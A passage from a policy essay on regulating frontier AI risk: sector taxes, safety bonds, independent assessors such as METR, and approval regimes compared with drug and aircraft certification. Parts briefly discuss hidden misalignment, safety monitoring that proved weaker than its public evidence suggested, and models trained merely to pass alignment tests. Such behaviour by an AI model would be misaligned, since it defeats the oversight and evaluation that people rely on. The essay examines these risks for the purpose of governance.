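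A separate tax on each sector can correct this. It equals the yearly chance of disaster, multiplied by the chance that the sector can't go back and by the lasting damage that its firms wouldn't bear. In the numerical example that Acemoglu and Lensman use, the chance that a disaster lies ahead is initially 20%, and it would take 20 years to arrive on average, so the yearly chance is about 1%. The chance of being unable to go back is one half. Future damage grows at 2.6% a year and the discount rate is 4%, which makes lasting damage worth about 71 times its yearly amount. If that yearly amount is four times the sector's output, and firms bear half of it, the tax starts at 71% of output:

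0.01 × 0.5 × 71.4 × 2 = 0.71.

If the technology improves faster, at 3.8% a year, the damage grows faster too, and the tax starts at five times the sector's output. No firm could pay that for long, so the tax would work as a ban. The best path to full adoption takes about 40 years in the slower case and almost 60 in the faster one. These durations depend on the assumption that society learns about the danger at the same speed however widely it uses the technology. Gans, in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows that learning about harms mainly through use generally favours faster adoption.

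A uniform tax would delay adoption in every sector but couldn't change the order in which sectors adopt the technology. Those with the least to lose would still go first, even if they could do the most harm to others. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which might be profitable for social media platforms and disastrous for democracy. The government could instead bar the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until it has proved reasonably safe. In the model, some restriction of this kind is always better than leaving firms alone, and combining it with a uniform tax is better still.

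This reasoning assumes that firms estimate the chance of disaster correctly. The sector taxes cover only the damage that firms wouldn't bear themselves, so an optimistic firm would still give too little weight to the rest, which is half of the total in the numerical example above. A ban on use in a sector would work whatever the firm believed.

### A bond forfeited without an accident

Tan, whose model of the AI race first appeared in December 2025, proposes requiring developers to deposit a large sum with an independent custodian before deployment. A developer would get the money back after deploying safely, but would lose it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not any harm followed. Even a developer that thought disaster impossible would therefore expect to lose the money if it deployed uncertified.

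In the running example, suppose certification requires $1.61 billion of care and the developer faces no liability. A bond slightly above $1.61 billion, far less than the $500 billion of possible damage, is enough to make certification the cheaper choice at any θ. But the developer would then certify the $2 billion system and release it at a net loss of $0.61 billion, as it would under an effective negligence rule. To prevent that, the certifier would have to refuse systems that are too dangerous even with good precautions, and the bond would have to exceed $2 billion.

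Tan calculates that the bond must equal twice the cost of global ruin, once for each of the two racers, and accepts that nobody could post so much. But Tan's equation multiplies the bond by the probability of misalignment, as if the developer lost it only when something went wrong. Under the proposal, a developer loses the bond for certain if it deploys without a certificate, and with that rule the same model requires a much smaller bond. If disaster has a 1% probability and would cost each racer $500 billion, the published formula gives a bond of $1 trillion, while certain forfeiture reduces it to $10 billion. An optimistic developer with θ = 0.1 would count the $1 trillion bond as an expected cost of only $1 billion, but would count a certain loss of $10 billion in full.

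The proposal needs a certifier whose findings other people can check, and a way to stop developers from deploying without posting a bond. A developer might also decide that winning the race is worth forfeiting the bond. Optimism makes this more likely, because the winner collects the prize only if no disaster happens, so a developer that underestimates the risk overvalues the prize. Tan would combine the bond with an agreement to share the winnings, so that a developer that waited for its certificate would not lose everything to a rival that didn't.

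## Can independent risk assessment replace the developer's own estimate?

Tan's safety bond and a tax based on an outside estimate are both only as good as the assessor who makes the estimate. An assessor can give an estimate privately to the developer, publish it, or pass it to a body that uses it to set a tax, an insurance premium or the terms of a permit.

A private estimate helps only as far as the developer believes it. Suppose the developer in the running example faces strict liability and has a belief ratio of 0.1. It puts the chance of an accident without precautions at 0.1%, and an assessor correctly tells it that the chance is 1%. If it gives the two estimates equal weight on a logarithmic scale, its new estimate is

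√(0.1% × 1%) ≈ 0.32%.

The developer now spends $0.46 billion on care instead of nothing, and the net loss from releasing the $2 billion system falls from $3 billion to $1.62 billion. But it still releases the system. It would withhold the system only if it gave the assessor's estimate about 74% of the weight, and a company that trusts its own engineers is unlikely to defer that much.

Publishing the estimate lets others pressure the developer. Customers and investors may respond, but mainly to the danger to themselves and the company. A published warning might do more by persuading legislators to act.

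If an assessor's estimate sets a tax, the developer doesn't have to believe the estimate but has a strong reason to influence the assessor. For the $4 billion system, halving the estimate would save the developer $0.69 billion.

### An experiment with factories and their auditors

Companies often choose and pay their own auditors. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when companies don't. They worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where factories with high pollution potential must submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory hired its own auditor and paid about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, which suggests that many auditors weren't taking all the measurements.

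The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two regions. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new system for two years. They chose an auditor at random for each of these plants and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

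Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but repeat readings showed that 59% exceeded it. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants in the new system, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest firms.

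The factories also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants in the new system, and the dirtiest plants had improved most. An accurate report put these plants at the greatest risk, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants. If the reports had gone to a body with no power to act on them, the factories might have kept polluting as much as before.

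The researchers introduced all the changes together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of each one. They argue that the changes support one another. For instance, higher pay without repeat readings would leave auditors free to take side payments, and repeat readings would be less effective if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired.

Random assignment would matter for AI even if every assessor were honest. Suppose five assessors estimate the risk of the $2 billion system, with the same independent errors as the five developers in the earlier calculation. If the developer can choose which estimate is used for its tax, it will choose the lowest, typically 31% of the true value, and release the system just as the most optimistic of those developers did. If the regulator picks an assessor at random, the estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. Averaging all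 five estimates on a logarithmic scale is more accurate, with about two-thirds of these averages falling within a factor of 1.6 of the true value.

The repeat readings are harder to copy for AI, because nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophe the way a second team can measure a factory's smoke ten days later. A regulator could have a second team rerun an assessment's tests and confirm that the promised safeguards exist. It could also pay assessors for accurate forecasts of near misses, which happen often enough for the forecasts to be scored. Neither method would show whether an assessor was right about the risk of a disaster that had never happened.

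### What outside assessors of AI can see

METR, the evaluation group whose October 2026 review was discussed earlier, is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that has assessed models from several of the leading developers. It already meets one of the Gujarat conditions, because donations fund its work and its income doesn't depend on its findings. But METR relies on AI companies for access to their models and free use of them, and a company that disliked its findings could withdraw that access.

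How much an assessor can conclude depends heavily on this access. When METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June, it ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and received a little extra information from the company. The tasks were not hard enough to show the limit of the model's abilities. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said it would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic to be more confident.

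For the next version, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with a staff member and ten working days of access to the model. METR (2026) did the assessment without pay and drafted the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text.

Access to a developer's evidence is of little use to an assessor who lacks the expertise to interpret it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a survey of how staff used the models. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", and METR knew from its own research that people answer such surveys inaccurately. It would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. It accepted the conclusion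 because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

This review was useful to Anthropic, which planned to revise its report. But someone who learned only that METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion would not have known that METR found the company's evidence inadequate.

People with the expertise to assess AI risk tend to know the people they are assessing. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would fail the independence rules for accountants, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it has.

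Gyges was responding to a September proposal from Dario Amodei that every leading developer give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic began its own version on October 15. According to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, six METR staff received nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and the company cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

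Gyges is right that this differs from banking, where the supervisor's orders have the force of law. METR can tell the public that a system is dangerous, but the company decides what to do about it. The new access could still make METR's estimates considerably better, which would matter if a government later decided to use them.

### METR's October review of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment. A commentary for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic's previous report had rated this risk "very low".

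Anthropic argued that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and that severe hidden misalignment present in all situations was "very unlikely". It also argued that if a model were misaligned, safeguards such as monitoring would often prevent a catastrophe.

METR's task was to judge whether this argument supported the "low" rating. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as "relatively lightweight". The reviewers relied solely on the internal version of the report, and Anthropic had engaged them before it introduced the new access arrangements. Anthropic had the right to block the review or redact any part of it but did neither, and the changes METR made after hearing the company's comments did not alter any conclusion.

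The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who read only the public report would therefore have been too confident in that monitoring.

Their best guess was still that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on the safeguards and alignment training. They thought the models probably could not have caused a catastrophe even if misaligned.

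A verdict that rests on a model's lack of ability stops holding once a successor has that ability, whereas good safeguards might keep working as models improve, at least for a while. The evidence about ability was also incomplete, because METR's tests in June had failed to find the limit of what Mythos 5, one of the main models in Anthropic's report, could do.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk, which makes their verdict less reassuring. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that a company's models are highly dangerous, and that a review would rate safe models "low risk" 90% of the time and dangerous ones 60% of the time. After a "low risk" verdict, the chance that the models are dangerous falls only to about 7%. If the review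 gave dangerous models that verdict only 5% of the time, the chance would fall to 0.6%.

### When the evidence stays private

In November, METR completed a more thorough assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. But METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

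According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping other AI developers. METR could still freely publish its main conclusions about risk and state which kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

One difference between the public and private versions is known. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public statement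 was accurate as a best guess, but it concealed how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain it was.

Confidentiality is a smaller problem when an assessment is used to set a tax than when it is meant to persuade the public. A tax authority could see the evidence in private, as it already sees companies' accounts. But rival experts could not check the assessor's reasoning, so the authority would need staff able to check it.

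### From "low" to a number

A tax authority would have to convert a verdict such as "low" into a probability before using it. Anthropic's report calls severe, pervasive hidden misalignment "very unlikely" and safeguards "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. One reader might take this to mean a 1% chance of misalignment and a 25% chance that the safeguards fail, while another might take it to mean 10% and 45%. If a misaligned model would certainly attempt a catastrophe, the probability of disaster is 0.25% for the first reader and 4.5% for the second. With damage of $500 billion, a tax equal to the expected damage would be $1.25 billion or $22.5 billion.

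An independent assessor's risk estimate would still need a basis. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there is no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has just taught the models to pass those tests. Cotra worries that people are planning to have outsiders "verify" and "audit" safety claims when companies have not yet made claims precise enough to verify.

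Past disasters don't supply a number either. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, start from a standard insurance formula, in which the total loss over a period *t* is the sum of the losses from each event:

*X*(*t*) = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*_*N*(*t*).

Here *N*(*t*) is the number of events in time *t*, and each *Z* is the damage done by one of them. If events happen at an average rate *r* and the size of each loss doesn't depend on the number of events, the expected loss is *r* × *t* × the average *Z*. For car crashes, an insurer can estimate *r* and the average *Z* from its records. There are no records of AI catastrophes, so a forecaster who relied only on past losses would estimate a loss of zero. Worse, nobody can list all the kinds of catastrophe whose rates need estimating.

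Carpenter and colleagues propose filling gaps in the list with imagined scenarios. One group writes detailed scenarios of what might go wrong, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates the likelihood and damage of each. Decision-makers then combine the results, and the process repeats, with each group learning from the other's work. In the model, each round identifies some possible disasters that no one had imagined before, so the estimate covers more of the total risk.

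The American government already runs an exercise like this for terrorism. In 2024, it asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 on a Tuesday morning. The scenario specified the amount of explosive and the direction of the wind. But the insurers didn't have to estimate the probability of the attack, and probability is the part of expected harm that an AI developer with a low belief ratio gets wrong.

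Detailed scenarios can help with the probability by splitting it into parts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance each year that a terrorist group tries to make a pathogen with an AI system's help. If it tries, it has a 10% chance of getting past the safeguards. If it gets past them, it has a 5% chance of making the pathogen, and then a 50% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The yearly probability of disaster is

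0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.05%,

and the expected harm is $0.5 billion a year.

Assessors can look for evidence on each step separately. For example, they can attack the safeguards and measure how often the attacks succeed. They can also use the scenario to estimate the value of a precaution. If better safeguards halved the chance of getting past them, expected harm would fall by $0.25 billion a year, and the tax should fall by the same amount.

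Errors in the steps multiply, though, so an assessor who overestimated each of the four by 50% would get a final figure about five times too high. The assessor must also estimate the probability of each step given that the earlier ones succeeded, because a group skilled enough to defeat the safeguards is probably also better than average at biology.

Carpenter and colleagues' analysis supports keeping the scenario writers independent of the underwriters. A writer who also had to defend a probability might leave out strange scenarios that don't seem worth the trouble, but a list based on experience will miss those same scenarios. Someone who has spent weeks making a disaster vivid may also come to think it probable, even though every added detail makes the exact story less likely. Underwriters who didn't write it can judge it more calmly. The method is therefore meant to limit exaggerated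 fears as well as complacency.

Independence still doesn't give the underwriters any data, and they might disagree as widely as the worried experts and sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's exercise. Working through scenarios might show which step they disagreed about, and tests could settle some of those disagreements. The estimates would also cover only the scenarios that somebody had thought of, so the total would be too low even if the underwriters were right about all of them.

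Even so, a tax based on an estimate within a factor of two of the true risk would be much better than one based on a very optimistic developer's own estimate, though nobody has shown that the scenario method can be that accurate.

### What the law requires

Neither of the main laws on frontier models that applied in 2026 makes every developer obtain an outside estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

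California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for assessing such risks and summarise its assessments when it releases a new frontier model. It must also disclose how far it involved outside evaluators, but it doesn't have to use any. The assessments don't have to include a probability. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in 2027.

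The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models and to assess and reduce their "systemic" risks. The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, but it lets developers assess the risk themselves and doesn't require a numerical estimate.

The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, goes further. Developers that sign it agree to use independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. They must also estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but they may express the estimate in words. Signing is voluntary, and a developer that declines can try to show compliance another way.

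Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to enforce these rules. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and it can restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. This comes closest to an assessment that binds a developer that disagrees with it, but the Commission must choose to start one, and no model needs its approval before release.

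## What changes when a sceptical party must approve deployment?

An approval rule reverses the usual default. The developer may not release a system until someone else agrees, and the approver agrees only if

benefit > cost of care + the approver's estimate of expected harm.

The developer's belief ratio still affects what it builds, which systems it submits and what evidence it collects about them, but no longer determines on its own what reaches the public. The approving party can stop a release, but it can't make a developer that overestimates risk go ahead with one.

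### Two ways for an approver to be wrong

Suppose the approver requires the level of care it estimates to be best. If its estimate is accurate, the approver refuses the $2 billion system in the running example and approves the $4 billion system with $1.61 billion of care.

An approver that thinks the risk is three times its true level demands $2.71 billion (ln 15) of care and believes that $1 billion of expected harm remains. It still approves, because the total of $3.71 billion is below the $4 billion benefit. The net gain is $0.96 billion, rather than the $1.39 billion under an accurate estimate, because the last precautions cost more than the harm they prevent. An approver that thinks the risk is five times its true level would demand $3.22 billion of care and expect a total cost of $4.22 billion. It refuses, and society forgoes the $1.39 billion. Approvers start to refuse when they overestimate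 the risk by a factor of about four.

Releasing a harmful system can cost more than blocking a useful one. Under strict liability, a developer with θ = 0.1 that makes its own decision releases the $2 billion system at a net loss of $3 billion. Even the approver that multiplies the risk by five would have prevented that loss. But θ = 0.1 is an extreme case. A developer with θ = 0.5 loses $0.92 billion on the $2 billion system and gains $1.08 billion on the $4 billion one. An approver that refused both would do worse than this developer if more than about 46% of applications were for the $4 billion system.

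An approver can also underestimate risk. If it estimates the risk at half its true level, it approves the $2 billion system, which the developer with θ = 0.5 would also have deployed.

An approver that leans towards caution may be preferable to an accurate one. Suppose an accurate approver only checks that benefits exceed costs, and leaves the level of care to a developer that will owe nothing after an accident. The developer of the $4 billion system will spend the least it can to pass, which is $0.30 billion on care. That leaves $3.70 billion of expected harm and almost no net gain. If the approver applied the same test but estimated the risk at three times its true level, the developer would have to spend $2.03 billion, and the net gain would be $1.31 billion.

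Caution also helps when the approver has to rely on the developer's claim about the benefit. If the developer of the $2 billion system claims it is worth $4 billion, an accurate approver will allow it with $1.61 billion spent on care, at a net loss of $0.61 billion. The approver that estimates the risk at three times its true level will demand care that costs more than the system is really worth, so the developer will drop the application.

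### One judge or several

In the earlier calculation, five developers could each release the same harmful system, and the chance that at least one would underestimate the risk enough to do so was 79%. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies the same effect among people who all want what is best for everyone. In its model, each person estimates the value of an initiative with a random error, and anyone can go ahead alone. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, a single person goes ahead wrongly 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one does is about 50%.

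Their remedies include a majority vote, which makes the median estimate decisive instead of the most optimistic one. They also consider letting one arbitrary member of the group decide, such as the tallest. This removes the group's bias towards action, but the decision then depends on one person's estimate, which may be wrong.

The table applies these rules to the running example. Five judges estimate the risk with the same independent errors as the five developers, and each votes for release if, by that judge's estimate, the benefit exceeds the total cost.

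| Who must agree | Chance of releasing the harmful $2 billion system | Chance of releasing the useful $4 billion system |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 79% | Almost 100% |
| One judge picked at random | 27% | 92% |
| A majority | 13% | 99.5% |
| All five | 0.1% | 65% |

Under a unanimity rule, the most pessimistic judge decides. That judge's estimate is typically 3.2 times the true risk with five judges and 4.7 times with ten. All ten judges would approve the useful system only 42% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues regard this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, and cite United Nations Security Council vetoes as an example. If harmful and useful systems are equally common, majority rule does better than unanimity here.

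A majority vote loses most of its advantage over a single judge if the judges tend to make the same mistakes. With a correlation of 0.8 between their errors, a majority would release the harmful system about 26% of the time, only slightly less often than a single judge would.

The choice of voters can also bias the result. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to carry out an initiative excludes people who thought it a bad idea and so never acquired the ability. A panel of frontier developers would have this flaw. Bostrom and colleagues also warn that if everyone defers to national law, the same problem arises among countries, because the one that judges the initiative most favourably will allow it. An AI developer refused in one country might release its system from another.

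Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that much of what people now call progress began with mavericks whom a majority would have stopped. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, probably could not have won a vote among colleagues with the same clearance. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on that concession. Its argument is a fair warning against requiring consent for everything, but the historical record may make mavericks look more successful than they were, since people remember spectacular successes better than failures. The record also contains no case in which a maverick's mistake ended human history, because nobody would have been left to record it.

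### Lessons from drugs and aircraft

In 1937, the American drug company S.E. Massengill checked a new liquid medicine for flavour, appearance and fragrance, then shipped 633 crates of it without anyone having tested whether it was poisonous. The medicine contained a chemical used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier AI models, begins with this disaster because the deaths led Congress to require evidence of safety before a drug went on sale.

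The first version of that law gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only 60 days to object. Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had rejected thalidomide, which turned out to cause birth defects, and most of the harm occurred abroad. Approval worked as intended in this case, because one sceptic's doubts were enough to keep the drug off the market even though its maker wanted to sell it.

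Drug regulators have an advantage that an AI regulator would lack. Carpenter and colleagues explain that when a new drug might damage the liver, doctors already know what liver damage looks like and what it costs, so the main unknown is how often it will happen. A trial with thousands of patients can estimate that frequency, but for a catastrophe that threatens everyone at once, one AI release provides only one observation. Medicine also took more than a century to develop the shared definitions, diagnostic tests and reporting systems that make it possible to count drug injuries. Daniel Carpenter, who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell had already questioned in 2024 whether test-based barriers to AI deployment would be feasible.

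*Certified Safe* bases its design mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. The FAA and the manufacturer agree on the requirements and the tests, and the manufacturer may sell the aircraft once the FAA is satisfied. *Certified Safe* calls this process remarkably successful, on the grounds that American commercial aviation has had only two deaths since 2010. That figure leaves out the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which happened in Indonesia and Ethiopia.

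The Boeing 737 MAX shows how an approver can end up relying on the manufacturer's risk estimate, which it was meant to replace with its own. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) reports that certification took 394 days from the first flight. The FAA had long delegated parts of certification to industry, and it expanded the practice in 2005. A government audit in 2015 found that one manufacturer approved 90% of the design decisions for its own aircraft.

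Suppose an AI regulator likewise accepted the developer's figures for nine-tenths of the risk and judged the rest accurately. With θ = 0.1, its overall estimate would be 19% of the true risk. It would approve the $2 billion system without precautions, and the net loss would be $3 billion, the same as without a regulator.

### Combining approval with liability and withdrawal

Henry and colleagues compare approval with liability and forced withdrawal in a model where nobody knows at first whether a product is good or bad. A firm pays for tests before launch, and each result shifts the probability that the product is good. The firm can abandon the product, keep testing or launch. More evidence arrives after launch, and the product can still be withdrawn. The firm earns the same income from a good product as from a bad one, so without regulation it would launch at once and never withdraw.

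The best mix of liability, approval and withdrawal depends on how much a good product benefits people who don't pay for it. If it doesn't benefit them at all, making the firm pay for all the harm is enough. If it benefits them a little, the regulator should combine approval and withdrawal with some liability, which discourages excessive testing. If it benefits them a lot, the firm has too little reason to test promising products, so the regulator should drop liability and set lenient standards for both approval and withdrawal.

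Large benefits to people who don't pay for AI appear to support easy approval and no lawsuits. But in the model, the firm and the regulator draw the same conclusions from the same evidence, so the firm is never more optimistic than the regulator. A developer with a low θ would respond less to liability than the model assumes, which strengthens the case for requiring approval. It would also expect good results and so need less encouragement to start testing, which weakens the case for leniency.

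In the main version of the model, a bad product does damage steadily, so withdrawing it limits the loss. Henry and colleagues find that many results survive when the damage comes suddenly. But if the first sign that an AI system is dangerous is a catastrophe, withdrawing the system comes too late to prevent that loss.

Withdrawal may also be impossible in practice. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) analyses a related difficulty, in which the effects of an activity become visible only after it begins and undoing it is expensive. An approver that expects to be able to revisit its decision can be more lenient at first. An approver should therefore want stronger evidence before a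 developer publishes a model's weights than before it releases the same model in hosted form.

### What the approver sees

A developer with a low θ sees little reason to look for dangers, so it may in good faith submit little evidence about them. An approver can refuse deployment for lack of evidence, whereas under liability that lack has no consequences for the developer before an accident. Approval therefore gives even a complacent developer a reason to investigate, if the approver knows which tests to ask for.

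The developer could still run many tests and submit only the most reassuring results. To make this harder, *Certified Safe* proposes that the regulator set the requirements during training and that the developer plan an experiment for each requirement before running any experiments. The regulator would verify the results.

But suitable tests may not exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the most important requirements of a proposed federal framework, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, rely on methods nobody has yet developed. An approver would then have to decide what to do with inconclusive evidence. In its October verdict on Anthropic, for example, METR's best guess was that risk was low, but it found the evidence inadequate. A rule based on the best guess might allow Anthropic's models,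 while one that required a confident demonstration of safety would not.

The approver's own interests can also distort its decisions. Henry and colleagues assume a regulator that maximises social welfare, but acknowledge that industries can capture specialised regulators, which then serve the firms they oversee. Close ties between AI developers and their current assessors add to this danger. Even without outside influence, a regulator can become too cautious, because the public will blame it for approving a system that causes a disaster but may never hear about a useful system it refused.

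### Delay

The FDA's experts have six to ten months to decide on an application, and a drug takes twelve years on average to go from preclinical testing to approval. AI models become outdated much faster. Suppose the $4 billion system would deliver its value evenly over one year, until a successor replaced it. A six-month review would halve the benefit to $2 billion, less than the $2.61 billion cost of care and expected harm. Any review longer than about four months would make this otherwise useful system not worth releasing.

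The loss would be smaller if successors had to wait for approval too, because each model would then stay in use longer. Review could also overlap with training, as *Certified Safe* proposes. But a short deadline is safe only if a missed deadline counts as refusal. If it counts as approval, an understaffed agency will let through systems it had no time to review.

### Use inside the laboratory

Some of the risk from a new model comes before release, so an approver that acts only at release cannot prevent all of the harm. A developer's staff may use the model for months before the public does, and a thief could steal it as soon as training ends. In the running example, if a fifth of the risk from the unprotected system arose before release, refusing the release would still leave $1 billion of expected harm. The developer could also keep using the refused model to help build its successor.

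*Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned deployment, including internal use, first among five major challenges to its scheme. To address this, it proposes that developers get permission before training any model that would use more than a set amount of computing power. They would have to describe the model, estimate how its abilities would develop and show that agreed security measures were in place. The regulator would monitor the training. Enforcement would be harder once training ended, because the regulator can see a large cluster of chips more easily than it can see what employees do with a finished model. The scheme therefore calls for stronger protection for whistleblowers as well. A threshold based on computing power may also catch harmless models.

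If developers need permission before training, the approver also has to make a much harder forecast. It must estimate the risk of a system that doesn't exist yet, and most of its information will come from an optimistic developer.

### Who could block a release in late 2026?

The American government has already held back models without a law requiring its approval. An executive order of June 2 stated that it did not create a licensing requirement, but ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. On June 26, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, and in July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank,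 argues that these steps amount to secret licensing.

This arrangement gave the decision to someone other than the developer, as an approval rule requires. But the administration finalised its "voluntary" framework in August without publishing it, so outsiders can't tell whether its decisions follow from estimates of risk. The think tank warns that a president could use the same power to favour one company over a rival, or to give one political party early access to a model. It wants Congress to authorise temporary restrictions, subject to mandatory disclosure and court review.

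Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) offers lawmakers several options. An independent evaluator would review each large developer's risk report. A government agency could seek to prohibit further deployments if the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, or if the evaluation was missing, rushed or carried out by someone unqualified. One suggested safeguard against overreach would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. A regulator more worried than the evaluator could then not act on that concern, so the choice of evaluator would be decisive. The framework suggests that agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random.

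The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in the autumn is narrower. *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that the government could block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of human control. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), registered evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report such a risk to the Commerce Department. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the findings. Evaluators would still have reason to please developers that might hire them again, as auditors did with factories in the Gujarat experiment.

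The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a judge. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, expects much to depend on the burden of proof and the meaning of "imminent". The $2 billion system in the running example, for instance, has a 1% chance of doing $500 billion of damage. An approver weighing expected harm would refuse it, but a judge might well decide that a 1% chance is not imminent.

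In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) says Anthropic's draft bill would arguably make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now, and calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. The first claim is plausible because the Commerce Department acted quickly in June, although it did so with little protection against abuse. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that, after similar criticism from safety advocates, Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

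Dario Amodei went further in a new essay on November 30. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the essay called for mandatory testing by government agencies or testers they license, alongside the embedded evaluators proposed in September. The essay also called for "blocking the training or deployment" of models that cross certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Such a law could affect use inside the laboratory, because it could stop a model from being trained.

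| Arrangement | Who could block a release | Grounds for blocking |
|---|---|---|
| *Certified Safe* | A regulator | The developer has not demonstrated safety |
| Federal practice in summer 2026 | The administration | Unpublished |
| Anthropic's June framework | An agency, or a court at its request | The evaluator finds a significant catastrophic risk, or the evaluation is missing or inadequate |
| Anthropic's October draft bill | A judge, at the Commerce Department's request | An imminent risk above the thresholds for deaths, injuries or damage |
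| Amodei's November proposal | Left to legislation | The model passes a capability threshold without matching safeguards |

All of these could let an outsider stop a release, but only *Certified Safe* clearly requires permission before any covered model is released. Under the October draft, a release would go ahead if nobody could prove anything about the model.

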